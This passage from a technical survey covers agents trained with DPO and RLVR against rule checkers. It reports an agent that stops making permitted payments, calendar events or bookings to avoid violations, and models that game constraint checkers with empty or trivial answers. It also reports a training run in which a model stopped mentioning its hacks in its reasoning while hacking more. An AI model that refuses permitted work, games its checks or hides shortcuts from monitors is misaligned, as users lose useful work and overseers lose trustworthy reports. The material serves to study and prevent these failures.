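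| Tool | Permitted uses in the training runs | Permitted calls per 100 test runs, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a file (no rule applies) | 81 | 8.4 | 8.0 |
| Send money | 0 | 24.4 | 2.2 |
| Create a calendar event (travel) | 25 | 16.7 | 0.0 |

The agent kept using the tool that no rule restricts and nearly stopped making payments, even ones the gate would allow. The drop in payments is less bad than it looks, because some of the earlier payments came from attacks that the gate had failed to catch. The completion rate for banking tasks stayed at 40.0%.

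The share of travel tasks the agent completed under attack fell from 33.3% to 16.7%. Two of the six travel tasks required a calendar event, and the agent's success rate on them fell from 64.3% to zero. It did slightly better on the other four, so the entire loss came from the agent abandoning the calendar tool. This result comes from two tasks and one training run, but the agent made no calls to the tool in 42 runs, which is hard to explain by chance.

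### Why both kinds of example are needed

If the agent sees payments only in rejected runs, the data fit two different lessons equally well: never send money, or never send money to someone the user did not name. A simplified model shows how a penalty spreads from one situation to the other. Let the log-odds of making a payment (the logarithm of the probability of paying divided by that of not paying) be

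t + s · u

where u is 1 if the user did not name the recipient and 0 if they did. The number t is the general tendency to pay, and s is the effect of an unnamed recipient. At the start both are 0, so the agent pays half the time in either situation.

Every rejected payment has u = 1. Since t and s contribute equally to its log-odds, each training step lowers both by the same amount. When both reach −2, the agent makes a forbidden payment 1.8% of the time, but it also makes only 12% of the permitted payments, although no example penalized them. If preferred runs with permitted payments hold t at 0, s can fall to −4 instead. The agent then makes forbidden payments at the same 1.8% rate and still makes 50% of the permitted ones.

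The agent stopped using the calendar tool even though the training runs included 25 permitted uses of it. This may have happened because forbidden uses outnumbered permitted ones. To test this, Yu built new pairs in which each tool had at most twice as many rejected uses as permitted ones. Across all three areas, the share of completed tasks rose to 43.9%, with violations in 11.0% of runs. The gain came from the office tasks. Completion of travel tasks stayed at 16.7%, and the agent still solved neither calendar task.

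DPO may make little use of some examples of permitted calls. If both runs in a pair create the event the user wanted, the effect of that call on training largely cancels out. Only the rejected run goes on to create a forbidden event, so training still discourages use of the tool. Pairs in which the rejected run omits a permitted call would encourage its use.

The agent must also base its decision on the right difference between the situations. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), agents trained with reinforcement learning chose tools based on superficial cues in the prompt when those cues usually appeared in tasks that needed those tools. The habit largely disappeared when the cue and the task matched less than about 80% of the time. If nearly all permitted calendar events in Yu's data shared some other feature, the agent could have learned that feature instead of the rule. Permitted and forbidden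 examples are most informative when they differ in little except what the rule is about.

Yu tried something close to this as a test, though not as training data. In 41 situations, the same conversation could lead to a permitted or a forbidden call of the same tool:

| Agent | Permitted call (%) | Forbidden call (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 19.5 | 56.1 | 24.4 |
| DPO on the gate's pairs | 24.4 | 0.0 | 75.6 |
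| DPO on violation-free failures | 22.0 | 43.9 | 34.1 |

The trained agent made slightly more permitted calls than the untrained one and no forbidden calls, so it had learned more than avoidance. All ten of its permitted calls were payments or emails, and it never booked a hotel or created a calendar event. Training coverage does not explain this pattern well, because the training runs contained 25 permitted uses of the calendar tool but none of the tool for sending money. Thirteen of the 41 test conversations had also appeared in the rejected training runs, which may have made the test easier. Counting training examples of each kind gives a useful warning, but it does not predict well which tools an agent will stop using.

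### When the agent stops acting

Yu found the most extreme avoidance in τ²-bench, where an agent serves a simulated airline customer and can change bookings. A fine-tuned agent completed 40.0% of the tasks and made 0.78 changes per conversation, 46.8% of which broke a rule. After DPO on pairs chosen using the rules, the agent made no changes in any of 60 conversations. It therefore broke no rule about changes, and it still completed 31.7% of the tasks, presumably those in which the booking should not be changed.

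The cause is how this benchmark defines success. An agent succeeds if the database ends up in the expected state, so a forbidden change usually makes the task fail. Between 95% and 99% of the successful runs already followed the rules, so checking the rules made little difference when choosing good examples. The rejected runs consisted largely of booking changes, which many tasks require. A control that chose failures without using the rules also reduced changes, to 0.40 per conversation, but did not eliminate them.

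An agent can avoid breaking rules by doing nothing, which *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) calls the inaction trap. When Li and Shi penalized forbidden actions without rewarding completed tasks, success fell to zero in every training run. To avoid this, they keep the reward for success and add credit for the compliant action, such as checking a customer's identity before making a change. They also start training with a few scripted examples of compliant behaviour, so that there is some to reward.

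In a test with real shell commands, this kind of penalty reduced harmful actions from 3.71 to 0.66 per task, while productive actions rose from about 4 to 13. The agent solved only about one task in ten with or without the penalty, so the test can't show whether caution would make a more capable agent complete fewer tasks. Rewarding success doesn't fully protect against excessive caution either. The travel agent stopped using its calendar even though all of Yu's preferred runs had completed their tasks.

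### New tasks and new tools

Developers cannot collect examples of every situation, so it matters whether an agent carries a rule over to unfamiliar ones. Yu trained an agent on the banking and travel tasks alone and tested it on the office tasks, which have their own four rules:

| Training | Runs with a violation (%) | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8 | 34.8 |
| Filtering, without office tasks | 28.8 | 41.7 |
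| Filtering and DPO, without office tasks | 16.7 | 42.9 |
| Filtering and DPO, all three areas | 14.1 | 46.0 |

The agent that had never trained on office tasks came within 2.6 points of the one that had. Yu interprets this as a general disposition not to act on targets the user did not name. The results for individual tools suggest a narrower effect. The improvement was largest for email and calendar events, whose tools the office and travel tasks share. The share of runs with a forbidden email fell from 16.1% to zero, and the share with a forbidden calendar event fell from 22.6% to 8.3%. Only the office tasks involve deleting files, and the share of runs with a forbidden deletion rose from 3.9% to 8.3%. Some of the transfer may also come from the agent avoiding the shared tools, which a count of violations can't distinguish from following the constraints.

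Varying the tools during training may help the agent learn a rule independently of the tools' names. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 300 short tasks with rules about which tools to call and in what order. They swapped the tools between tasks and sometimes added an extra call, so that memorizing a sequence would not work. On held-out patterns, including tasks with unfamiliar tool names, accuracy rose by 38 points and compliance by 17.5. Compliance made up only half of the reward, and the rest depended on the answer and on similarity to a model solution. The tools only did simple arithmetic, so switching to a new tool name was a much smaller change than switching from sending emails to deleting files.

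*DIVE* (2026) supports the same approach with more realistic tools. Adding different tools and tasks improved performance with unfamiliar tools more than adding examples of the same kind. At larger scale, adding examples of the same kind made results worse on most of the tests. However, *DIVE* measured whether agents completed their tasks, so it is still untested whether agents trained on more variety also learn when a new tool is forbidden.

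## Satisfying the checker instead of the constraint

Gaps in the rules can let a model pass its checker more often while its answers become less useful. This is reward hacking.

### What counts as reward hacking

A change from one policy to another is reward hacking if it raises the average reward from the checker (J_R) but lowers the average of what the person actually wants (J_C), such as the share of correct outputs. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) takes this definition from Skalse and colleagues, who call a reward hackable if any such pair of policies exists. Almost any checker that gives false passes is hackable by that standard, so what matters in practice is whether training raises J_R while lowering J_C.

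Suppose that 40 of every 100 kettle texts pass before training and 35 of those are good. If 90 pass after training but only 20 of them are good, this is reward hacking, because the shop gets fewer good texts than before. If 60 of the 90 are good, it is not reward hacking, even though false passes have risen from 5 to 30, because the shop gets more good texts. The definition does not require the model to intend anything.

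A single false pass may be accidental. For example, a model might misinterpret the request and describe a toaster, and the checker might happen to accept the text. Such errors become reward hacking only when training makes them more common at the expense of good outputs.

Avoiding permitted actions is harder to classify. After DPO, Yu's airline agent stopped making any booking changes, even permitted ones, and completed fewer tasks. If the reward counts only forbidden changes, this is reward hacking, because the agent eliminated violations while its service got worse. But the preferred runs in Yu's training data had also completed their tasks, and the agent's score fell by that combined standard. By that measure, the agent had overgeneralized from the data rather than hacked the reward.

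Sometimes the request and the constraint conflict. A recipe that may not repeat any word can use "butter" and "the" only once each, so even the best compliant recipe will be worse than an ordinary one. The constraint itself causes that loss in quality. But the one-word answer "butter" would also pass the check, and a model that moves from awkward but usable recipes to answers like this is hacking the reward. A fair test for reward hacking therefore compares two policies' answers to the same constrained prompt.

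### Higher constraint scores, worse answers

IFBench attaches a constraint to a user's request and checks only the constraint. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues also measured response quality. Three language models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated from 1 to 10 how well each output answered the request. Among leading models, those that met more constraints tended to give worse answers. All the models tested did well when they received the request alone. Adding the constraint lowered quality most in the models with the highest constraint scores.

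In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a full explanation that scored 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it returned only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,", which passed the check but scored 2.00. Both responses came from the same trained model, so the scores do not show what training changed. A full explanation can easily contain exactly five numbers, so a real conflict between the constraint and the task does not explain the drop.

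Yoon and colleagues compared three pairs of Olmo 3 models from before and after reinforcement learning. In each pair, the later version met more constraints but gave worse answers. But the reinforcement learning also covered other tasks, so this comparison cannot show that the constraint checks were responsible.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence. The researchers used GRPO to train five models on 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints each, and the reward was the share of constraints met. The models were Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, each with and without written reasoning, and Tulu 3 8B after DPO. Average constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, but quality fell in all five models, from an average of 4.51 to 2.96.

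Part of this loss could come from obeying the constraints. On prompts where the original model failed the check and the trained model passed, quality fell by 2.05 points, and some of those failing answers may have been good because they ignored the constraint. But quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where both models passed. The original answers had already met those constraints, so meeting them did not require lower quality.

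Individual answers show the same pattern. One prompt asked for an explanation of a piece of Python code, with no word used more than five times. The original Qwen3-1.7B gave a short, accurate explanation that passed and scored 7. After training, the model answered only "config", which passed and scored 1. Another prompt asked for definitions of four musical forms in a list marked with "!?!?" instead of bullet points. The original model defined all four but got the format wrong, while the trained one used the right markers but listed only the names. Across the prompts, this model's average answer shrank from 485 to 152 tokens. Across all five models, constraint satisfaction rose most and quality fell most for constraints on words, where the original models had been weakest.

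Language models, not people, gave the quality scores, and GPT-5.6 Sol was the only grader in the training experiment. Its instructions asked for depth and creativity as well as accuracy, so it may have marked down some short answers that would have satisfied a user. This is unlikely to explain the whole decline, because training on the checks improved only 14 of 45 scores on three other benchmarks that grade answers against more specific criteria. On ComplexBench, the score for usefulness and factual accuracy fell for all five models, while the score for format and length rose for four.

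*IFDecorator* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes four kinds of trick seen in model outputs: copying a placeholder from the prompt, filling a list with empty entries, repeating a word or letter to reach a count, and copying section markers without writing the sections. For example, a model asked for a blog title in double angle brackets "like <<title>>" can return "<<title>>" itself. The researchers wrote trap prompts that invite these tricks and measured how often the model used them, without counting the results toward the reward. The rate peaked at 65.7% when only code checked the outputs during training. It would probably be lower on ordinary requests, which aren't written to invite the tricks.

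### The term missing from the reward

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain what the checker's reward leaves out. Let x be the request, c the constraint and y the answer. The probability of an answer, given both the request and the constraint, is

p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) · p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The denominator is the same for every answer, so the best answer is the one that maximizes

log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x)

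The first term measures how well the answer meets the constraint, and the checker's reward stands in for it. The second term measures how plausible the answer is as a response to the request alone, and nothing in the reward corresponds to it. If two texts each have 46 words and name the price, but one describes the kettle and the other a toaster, they differ only on the second term.

The missing term can be estimated by averaging the log-probability that a frozen copy of the original model assigns to each token of an answer, given only the request. For Qwen3-1.7B, this average fell from −1.50 to −5.91 during training, which means the typical probability of a token dropped from about 22% to 0.3%. A high average doesn't guarantee a good answer, because repetitive text is also very predictable, so the researchers' remedy has to guard against repetition.

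The KL penalty in the RLVR objective partly compensates for the missing term, because it ties the policy to a reference policy that usually answers the request. At the optimum of that objective, two outputs with the same reward keep the ratio of probabilities they had before training. Average quality could still fall at the optimum on prompts where short, empty answers pass more often than full ones, but it should hardly change on prompts the original model already passed. Quality fell by 1.26 points on those prompts, which suggests that training moved probability from better passing answers to worse ones. The penalty was very weak (β was 0.001), and the model may have learned to give short answers because they helped with hard constraints, then given them on easier ones too.

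### Listing the answers instead of finding the rule

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found a similar shortcut in logic problems. Each problem describes some trains and their cars and states which trains go east and which go west. The model must write a general rule, in a logic programming language, that explains the directions. For instance:

- train0 has a red car and goes east.
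- train1 has a blue car and goes west.

A good answer gives a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The usual checker applies the model's rule to the trains in the problem and compares the results with the stated directions. It therefore also accepts "train0 goes east, train1 goes west", which repeats the data without explaining it.

To catch this, the researchers checked every answer a second time on a renamed copy of the problem, in which train0 might become t1 and train1 might become t2. The colours and other properties stayed the same. A rule about red cars works on both versions, but a list of names fails on the copy because no train there is called train0. The researchers counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the first check but failed the second.

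OpenAI's GPT-5 models and Olmo 3, all trained with RLVR, took the shortcut. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which Helff and colleagues class as models without RLVR, never did. Some answers listed the eastbound trains. Others wrote the list to look like a rule, such as "a train goes east if it has car0_1, or ... or car10_1", where each name belongs to one car. Across the 20 levels of difficulty, the models together produced 40 shortcuts in the first ten and 458 in the last ten. GPT-5-mini took no shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

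This comparison does not isolate the effect of RLVR, because the two groups of models differ in many other ways. GPT-5-mini also took no shortcuts at low effort, which shows that RLVR training does not lead to shortcuts in every setting. To test the cause more directly, the researchers trained two identical models with Olmo 3's method, one with the usual checker and one with the renamed problems. With the usual checker, scores on the original and renamed problems began to diverge midway through training, and the gap kept widening. The gap stayed near zero when the reward was based on the renamed problems.

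The usual checker therefore caused the shortcut in that setting. However, a widening gap does not prove reward hacking in the strict sense, because the number of genuine rules could also have risen, but more slowly than the number of passes. All of these results come from one family of train problems, so it is unclear how common such shortcuts are elsewhere.

### When false passes take over

Moya and colleagues worked out when false passes spread during training. They assume a fixed checker that never fails a correct output, and training that follows the exact gradient of the reward in infinitely small steps. Let p be the share of outputs that pass and q the share of those passes that are false. The share of correct outputs is then p(1 − q), and it changes at the rate

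(1 − q) · dp/dt − p · dq/dt

The first part is the gain from more outputs passing, and the second is the loss from false passes making up a larger share of the passing outputs. Their Proposition 3.1 states that reward hacking occurs if and only if the loss exceeds the gain at some point during training. The reward never falls under this kind of training, so any drop in correctness comes with a rise in reward.

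Suppose 70% of outputs pass the check and 30% of those passes are false, so 49% of all outputs are correct. If training raises the pass rate to 72% and 31% of those passes are false, the share of correct outputs rises to 49.7%. If 33% are false instead, it falls to 48.2%, although the reward has improved by the same amount.

Proposition 3.2 gives the condition under which q grows. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in which a small change to the model's parameters most quickly raises the log-probability of correct outputs, false passes and rejected outputs. The share of false passes grows if and only if

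(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q · ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The first term is positive when whatever favours correct outputs over rejected ones favours false passes even more. Under a word limit, for example, good kettle texts are shorter than rejected ones, and an empty one-line text is shorter still. The second term is never negative, and it increases with q if the directions stay the same. As the policy writes more false passes, they therefore account for more of the reward, which can make them more frequent still. A sufficiently negative first term can prevent this growth.

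The condition becomes simple for one prompt with three possible outputs, each with its own adjustable score. The share of false passes then grows whenever the false pass is more likely than the correct output:

| Correct (%) | False pass (%) | Rejected (%) | Share of passes that are false | Correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 70 | falls | become more common |
| 10 | 20 | 70 | grows | become more common |
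| 15 | 75 | 10 | grows | become less common |

In the second row, the rejected output loses enough probability during training that both the correct output and the false pass gain. In the third, the rejected output has little probability left to lose, so the false pass gains probability and the correct output loses it. Results can therefore improve early in training and get worse later. Moya and colleagues saw this in a small simulation in which two thirds of outputs passed at the start. Correctness improved throughout when 10% of the initial passes were false, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell from the start at 50%.

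They also tested a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on a task built to invite hacking. Each prompt gives a code for the digits 1 and 2 and six digits to translate. If 1 becomes 12 and 2 becomes 21, then 1 2 2 1 1 2 becomes 122121121221. The checker looks only at the last two digits. The prompt also contains a hint whose last two digits are right and whose earlier digits include at least one mistake, so copying the hint passes the check. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and answers with a wrong ending. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO without a KL penalty:

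| | Outputs that pass (%) | Correct outputs (%) | Passes that are false (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 69.5 | 30.5 | 56.2 |
| After GRPO | 99.4 | 2.2 | 97.8 |

These figures are averages over five runs, which all changed in the same directions. Someone watching only the reward would have thought the model was nearly perfect. The collapse is so complete because the researchers had taught the model to copy hints and put a hint in every prompt, so the result is little evidence of how badly an ordinary checker would fail.

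Rewarding false passes does not always make them more common. Training with MBPP's weak tests rewarded many buggy programs, but their frequency did not increase, and the models still improved slightly.

### Penalizing what a model writes about its shortcuts

A check can also target the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning. A model can satisfy such a check by no longer mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning, even if it still takes them.

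Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions increased by 26%. The model left 11.2% of its hacks unmentioned at the start of training and 36.4% at the end. If the 26% increase reflects the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks would have increased about fourfold, from 11 to 46, while mentioned hacks would have fallen only from 89 to 80.

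In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end of training as at the beginning. This supports Google's view that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking in the affected run. That run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger runs. Developers who check a model's written reasoning for reward hacking still have good reason not to train on that reasoning.

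### Fixed data and fresh samples

Almost all of this evidence comes from RLVR, which trains on new outputs as the model generates them. DPO and KTO often train on a stored batch of outputs instead, and there are good reasons to expect less reward hacking from them.

When a model trains on fresh samples, a trick that is rewarded becomes more common, so it appears more often in the next batch and is rewarded more. If one in a hundred passing texts is an empty one-liner and that share doubles six times, empty one-liners make up 64% of the passes. In a stored batch, their share stays at one in a hundred however much the policy changes. Using a stored batch therefore removes the self-reinforcing part of the second term in Moya and colleagues' condition, because the false passes that training rewards no longer increase as the policy produces more of them. This is an inference from their formula,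 since their proofs cover only training on the current policy's outputs. Training on stored data also cannot reward a trick that is absent from the batch.

The first term of the condition has no such protection. If passing texts in the stored pairs are usually shorter than failing ones, DPO favours shorter texts, and the policy may write texts shorter than any in the data. No checker runs on those texts during training. Likelihood displacement can likewise move probability to outputs that nobody has examined. Longer training on fixed pairs can also do harm without any search for loopholes, as in the summarization experiment described earlier.

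KTO rewards any false pass in the stored data. Training only on failures never rewards false passes directly, but it may shift some probability from failures to false passes that are already common.

DPO's loss can fall without the pass rate rising. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* notes that no theoretical guarantee links the two. To look for reward hacking after DPO, a developer therefore has to sample new outputs and measure both their pass rate and quality.

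Few experiments have done this with a checker's verdicts. The two closest were described earlier. In Yu's main experiment with the policy gate, DPO on stored runs reduced violations. It also reduced successful attacks, which the gate did not measure, and hardly changed the share of completed tasks. In the melody experiment, training on stored pairs and failures reduced violations, and the melodies mostly became more like human-written ones. Neither result looks like reward hacking, but neither study searched for outputs that satisfy the rules trivially.

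Guo and colleagues came close to a direct comparison by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on their instructions with three alternatives to GRPO. The model scored 72.6% on IFEval before training, 71.5% after DPO, 72.1% after fine-tuning on passing outputs, and 72.6% after repeated rounds of DPO, compared with 83.7% after GRPO with an added check of the user's intent. The researchers do not give rates of hacking for the three alternatives. Even low rates would be weak evidence, because none of the three raised the score, and hacking might be more common with a method that did.

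The DPO versions of Olmo 3 gave better answers than the RLVR versions, but this isn't good evidence in favour of DPO. Olmo's DPO pairs set a strong model's answers against a weak model's and involved no checker, so the model had no reason to learn tricks that satisfy one.

Two other studies used learned reward models, which have different weaknesses from rule checks. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) ran repeated rounds of DPO, improving the responses between rounds, and found no consistent sign of reward hacking. Scores for mathematics, general knowledge and truthfulness stayed roughly stable. Such tests would probably miss a model that answers "config" when asked what a function does, because their questions include no constraint that such an answer could satisfy.

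Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, tested whether DPO on fixed data makes a model more or less prone to hacking later. They trained Qwen3-14B with three values of β, then continued training on fresh samples scored by a group of small reward models, and compared that reward with the model's accuracy on school mathematics. Hacking increased with β, although a larger β is meant to keep the policy closer to the reference. Their measure of accumulated damage was 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8, from the smallest β to the largest.

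This is weak evidence. There were only three conditions, and β also set the strength of the penalty in the second stage, so the effect may not come from DPO. The researchers propose that a large β makes the model's outputs less varied and therefore easier to push toward outputs the reward models misjudge, but the randomness of the model's choices after DPO was almost the same in all three conditions. The gap between reward and accuracy was also negative for most of the training, whereas hacking would make it positive.

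A better test would train the same model separately with DPO, KTO and GRPO, using the same prompts and checker, and compare answer quality at equal pass rates. If the pass rates differed, the method that learned least would look safest. The test should also include DPO with several rounds of new samples, because each round lets tricks that passed in one batch become more common in the next. DPO on fresh pairs performed about as well as GRPO in the maths and chat experiments described earlier, but a developer who resamples to get that benefit probably also takes on more of GRPO's risk.

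## Ways to keep training tied to the intended constraint

Moya and colleagues prove that even a complete log of a checker's verdicts is not guaranteed to show which passes were false. If training logs did show this, reward hacking would be easy to stop.

### Two worlds with the same record

Suppose the shop asks for a description of its K-200 kettle. The product wasn't in the policy's training data, so half its texts describe an electric kettle and half a stovetop one. The checker passes both because it checks only the word count and whether the price appears. Whichever type the K-200 really is, the texts describing the other type are false passes. The training record of prompts, outputs, verdicts and updates is the same in either case.

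If the shop sells the K-200 in both versions, every pass is correct, but the record doesn't change. A monitor that reads only the record therefore raises the alarm equally often whether or not false passes exist (Proposition 4.1).

Knowing that some passes are false isn't enough to identify them. Any prediction a monitor makes about an electric text is right in one world and wrong in the other, so the monitor errs at least half the time in at least one world (Proposition 4.2). Similarly, an update that makes stovetop texts rarer removes false passes in one world but correct texts in the other. No method that uses only the record can guarantee fewer false passes without losing correct outputs (Proposition 4.3).

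The proofs assume that the checker stays fixed and never fails a correct output, and that the record contains no other information about correctness. The record may already include every probability and gradient, so better logging would not help. Letting the checker fail correct outputs would not help either, because it only adds more possible worlds.

These results rule out a guarantee that holds in every possible world, but a monitor can still work well on a particular task. For example, a monitor that flags a summary made of the same word 80 times will nearly always be right, because its developer knows what a summary looks like, and that knowledge is not in the record.

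A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference policy but not in which direction, so it adds no information about the intended constraint. Suppose training follows the exact gradient and starts from the reference policy, which has pass rate p. With penalty coefficient β, the KL divergence then stays below (1 − p)/β, and the probability of a false pass changes by at most the square root of half that divergence. With p = 0.7 and β = 1, false passes could still rise by up to 39 percentage points. With β = 0.001, the value that Yoon and colleagues used, the bound is far above 100% and rules out nothing. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, the model kept using tricks at a high rate even with a KL penalty.

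### Auditing some of the passes

An audit finds out whether a particular pass is really correct, for example by looking up the K-200 in the shop's catalogue. Moya and colleagues use audits to correct each round of GRPO:

1. The policy writes a batch of outputs, and the checker passes or fails each one.
2. An auditor examines each passing output with probability ρ.
3. From the false passes in this sample, the method estimates which change to the model's parameters would make false passes more common. Each one counts 1/ρ times, to stand in for those that nobody examined.
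4. The method removes any part of this change that would also alter the pass rate.
5. After the usual GRPO step, it moves the parameters in the opposite direction to what remains.

Step 4 works because every pass is either correct or false. If false passes become rarer while the pass rate stays the same, correct outputs must become more common. In theory, false passes decline only while the correction discourages them more strongly than the checker's reward encourages them.

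The researchers tried this on their digit-translation task, in which copying a faulty hint satisfies the checker. The figures are averages over five runs:

| Training | Passes audited (%) | Correct outputs (%) | False passes, share of all outputs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | – | 30.5 | 39.1 |
| GRPO | 0 | 2.2 | 97.2 |
| GRPO with correction | 100 | 97.2 | 1.7 |
| GRPO with correction | 50 | 93.9 | 5.2 |
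| GRPO with correction | 25 | 95.2 | 4.4 |
| GRPO with correction, without step 4 | 100 | 98.4 | 1.2 |
| GRPO with correction, without step 4 | 25 | 96.1 | 3.4 |

Auditing a quarter of the passes required about 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for auditing them all. The differences between the audit levels were within the variation between runs. Leaving out step 4 did not harm the final result but slowed learning. After five of the 20 rounds, 65.6% of outputs were correct without step 4, compared with 85.0% with it.

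The task suits this method unusually well because most false passes come from copying the hint, which a few audits can reveal, and nearly a third of the outputs were correct from the start. The runs with full auditing also have limited practical use, since a developer who knows whether every pass is correct can reward only the correct ones. A useful comparison would be training with GRPO on only the audited outputs, using the auditor's verdict as the reward.

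The theory requires every passing output to have some chance of an audit. In a smaller simulation with a fixed set of audited outputs, false passes remained common when the set included few of them. Similarly, an auditor who reads only suspicious-looking texts will never penalize false passes that look normal. The theory also assumes that the auditor makes no mistakes.

### A bonus for plausible answers

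*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* proposes a remedy that needs no audits, called CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following). It measures the probability that the original model assigns to an answer given only the request, which is the term missing from the checker's reward. This probability cannot establish what the K-200 is, because a model with no training data about it may assign both descriptions equal probability. The limits that Moya and colleagues proved therefore still apply. CALIF also assumes that the original model answers ordinary requests well.

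Before training, the original model answers each prompt twice, once with the constraints and once without them. A frozen copy then computes the average log-probability per token of each answer, given the request alone. Call these values ℓ₀ for the answer with constraints and ℓ₁ for the answer without. During training, each new output has its own average, ℓ, and meets a share r of its constraints. If ℓ₀ is no higher than ℓ₁, the reward is

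| Average log-probability | Reward |
|---|---|
| ℓ below ℓ₀ | r |
| ℓ from ℓ₀ to ℓ₁ | r + 0.1 if r is above 0, otherwise 0 |
| ℓ above ℓ₁ | 0 |

Suppose ℓ₀ is −1.5 and ℓ₁ is −0.9 for the kettle prompt, which correspond to typical token probabilities of 22% and 41%. Three texts all name the price within 50 words:

- "Kettle, €24.50" is an unlikely way to answer the request. Its average is −3.2, so it earns 1.
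- A full description of 46 words has an average of −1.2 and earns 1.1.
- A text that repeats "a great kettle" 15 times before the price is very predictable. Its average is −0.5, so it earns 0.

GRPO magnifies the small bonus. When four outputs meet every constraint, the checker's reward alone gives the model no training signal. If the bonus raises one output's reward to 1.1 while the others stay at 1, its advantage is 1.73 and theirs is −0.58, the same as if it had passed and the others had failed. This may explain why bonuses from 0.001 to 1 all preserved quality in the tests.

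On the five models described earlier, CALIF reached 34.64% constraint satisfaction on IFBench with an average quality of 4.59 out of 10. Plain RLVR reached 44.93% with an average quality of 2.96. CALIF kept about 43% of plain RLVR's gain in constraint satisfaction without lowering average quality. On prompts where the original model failed the check and the trained one passed, quality fell by 0.28 points under CALIF and 2.05 under plain RLVR.

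Yoon and colleagues also used three benchmarks that grade answers against written criteria, which gave 45 comparisons. CALIF beat the original models in 40 of them and plain RLVR in 41. It lost to plain RLVR only on format, the score closest to the training rules. Plain RLVR may still be the better choice when another program will read the output and a format error would make it unusable.

Tests on Qwen3-1.7B show why the reward needs both limits:

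| Training | Constraints met (%) | Quality | Average log-probability | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Plain RLVR | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Bonus that grows with probability | 36.78 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.00 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.67 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

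Using probability itself as the reward led to long, repetitive answers that were even worse than those from plain RLVR. Without the lower limit, very short answers could earn the bonus. With a stronger KL penalty (β = 0.05), plain RLVR preserved the original quality, but the model met only 23.00% of the constraints.

CALIF takes little compute. It needs two answers per prompt before training and at most one extra pass of the frozen model over each new output. Many training set-ups already keep that model in memory for the KL penalty.

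Its main weakness is that it can reward plausible but false answers. For example, a fluent text that gets the kettle's capacity wrong can earn the full bonus. The upper limit can also wrongly fail good answers, because an answer that is more predictable than the stored one earns nothing. The lower limit can be too strict if the original model ignored the constraint. Its stored answer then reads like ordinary text, and a compliant answer that has to sound odd may miss the bonus. These last two problems may partly explain why CALIF meets fewer constraints than plain RLVR.

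### Judging intent and preference

A language model can judge more directly whether an output does what the user asked. In IFDecorator, Guo and colleagues use Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to work out the purpose of the instruction and decide whether the output fulfils it. The reward is 1 only if the output passes this intent check, the code checks and any style criteria.

Trip wires, the trap prompts described earlier, measure hacking separately from the reward. If their results counted toward the reward, the model could learn to avoid the hacks they detect while using others.

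In the reported experiments, the intent check reduced the rate of tricks on these prompts from 14.53% to 7.60%. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 83.73% on IFEval with the check and 90.0% without it, so a developer who chose between the two versions by IFEval score would pick the one that uses more tricks.

The 32B judge ran on eight GPUs, doubling the number needed to train the 7B model. A 7B judge reduced hacking almost as well, but the trained model's average score on 12 general benchmarks fell from 66.95 to 64.70. With the 32B judge, the average rose slightly to 67.18.

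An intent check also adds the judge's mistakes to the reward, and the policy can learn to exploit them. Nor did the check protect every part of an answer. On FollowBench, graded by GPT-4o, the 7B model's average rose from 52.0% to 56.1%, but its score on content requirements fell from 57.6% to 48.8%. The trip wires cover only four kinds of trick, so a model that rarely triggers them may still use others.

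Pyatkin and colleagues add a preference reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer, because the checks alone were not enough. One prompt combined a question about how far a flower shop should cut its prices with a requirement to use at least 972 words and several keywords. The model's output repeated the keywords over and over and did not address the shop.

If V is the reward from the checks and S the reward model's score, the combined reward is

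- V + 1 if V is above 0 and S is above 7,
- V − 0.5 if V is above 0 and S is 7 or less,
- V if V is 0 or less.

With V = 1 for a pass, a well-liked kettle text earns 2, an empty one that passes earns 0.5, and a failing one earns 0. The threshold of 7 is close to the reward model's average score. Applied to the 8B Tulu 3 model after DPO, the combined reward gave these results:

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
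|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Checks only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Checks and reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

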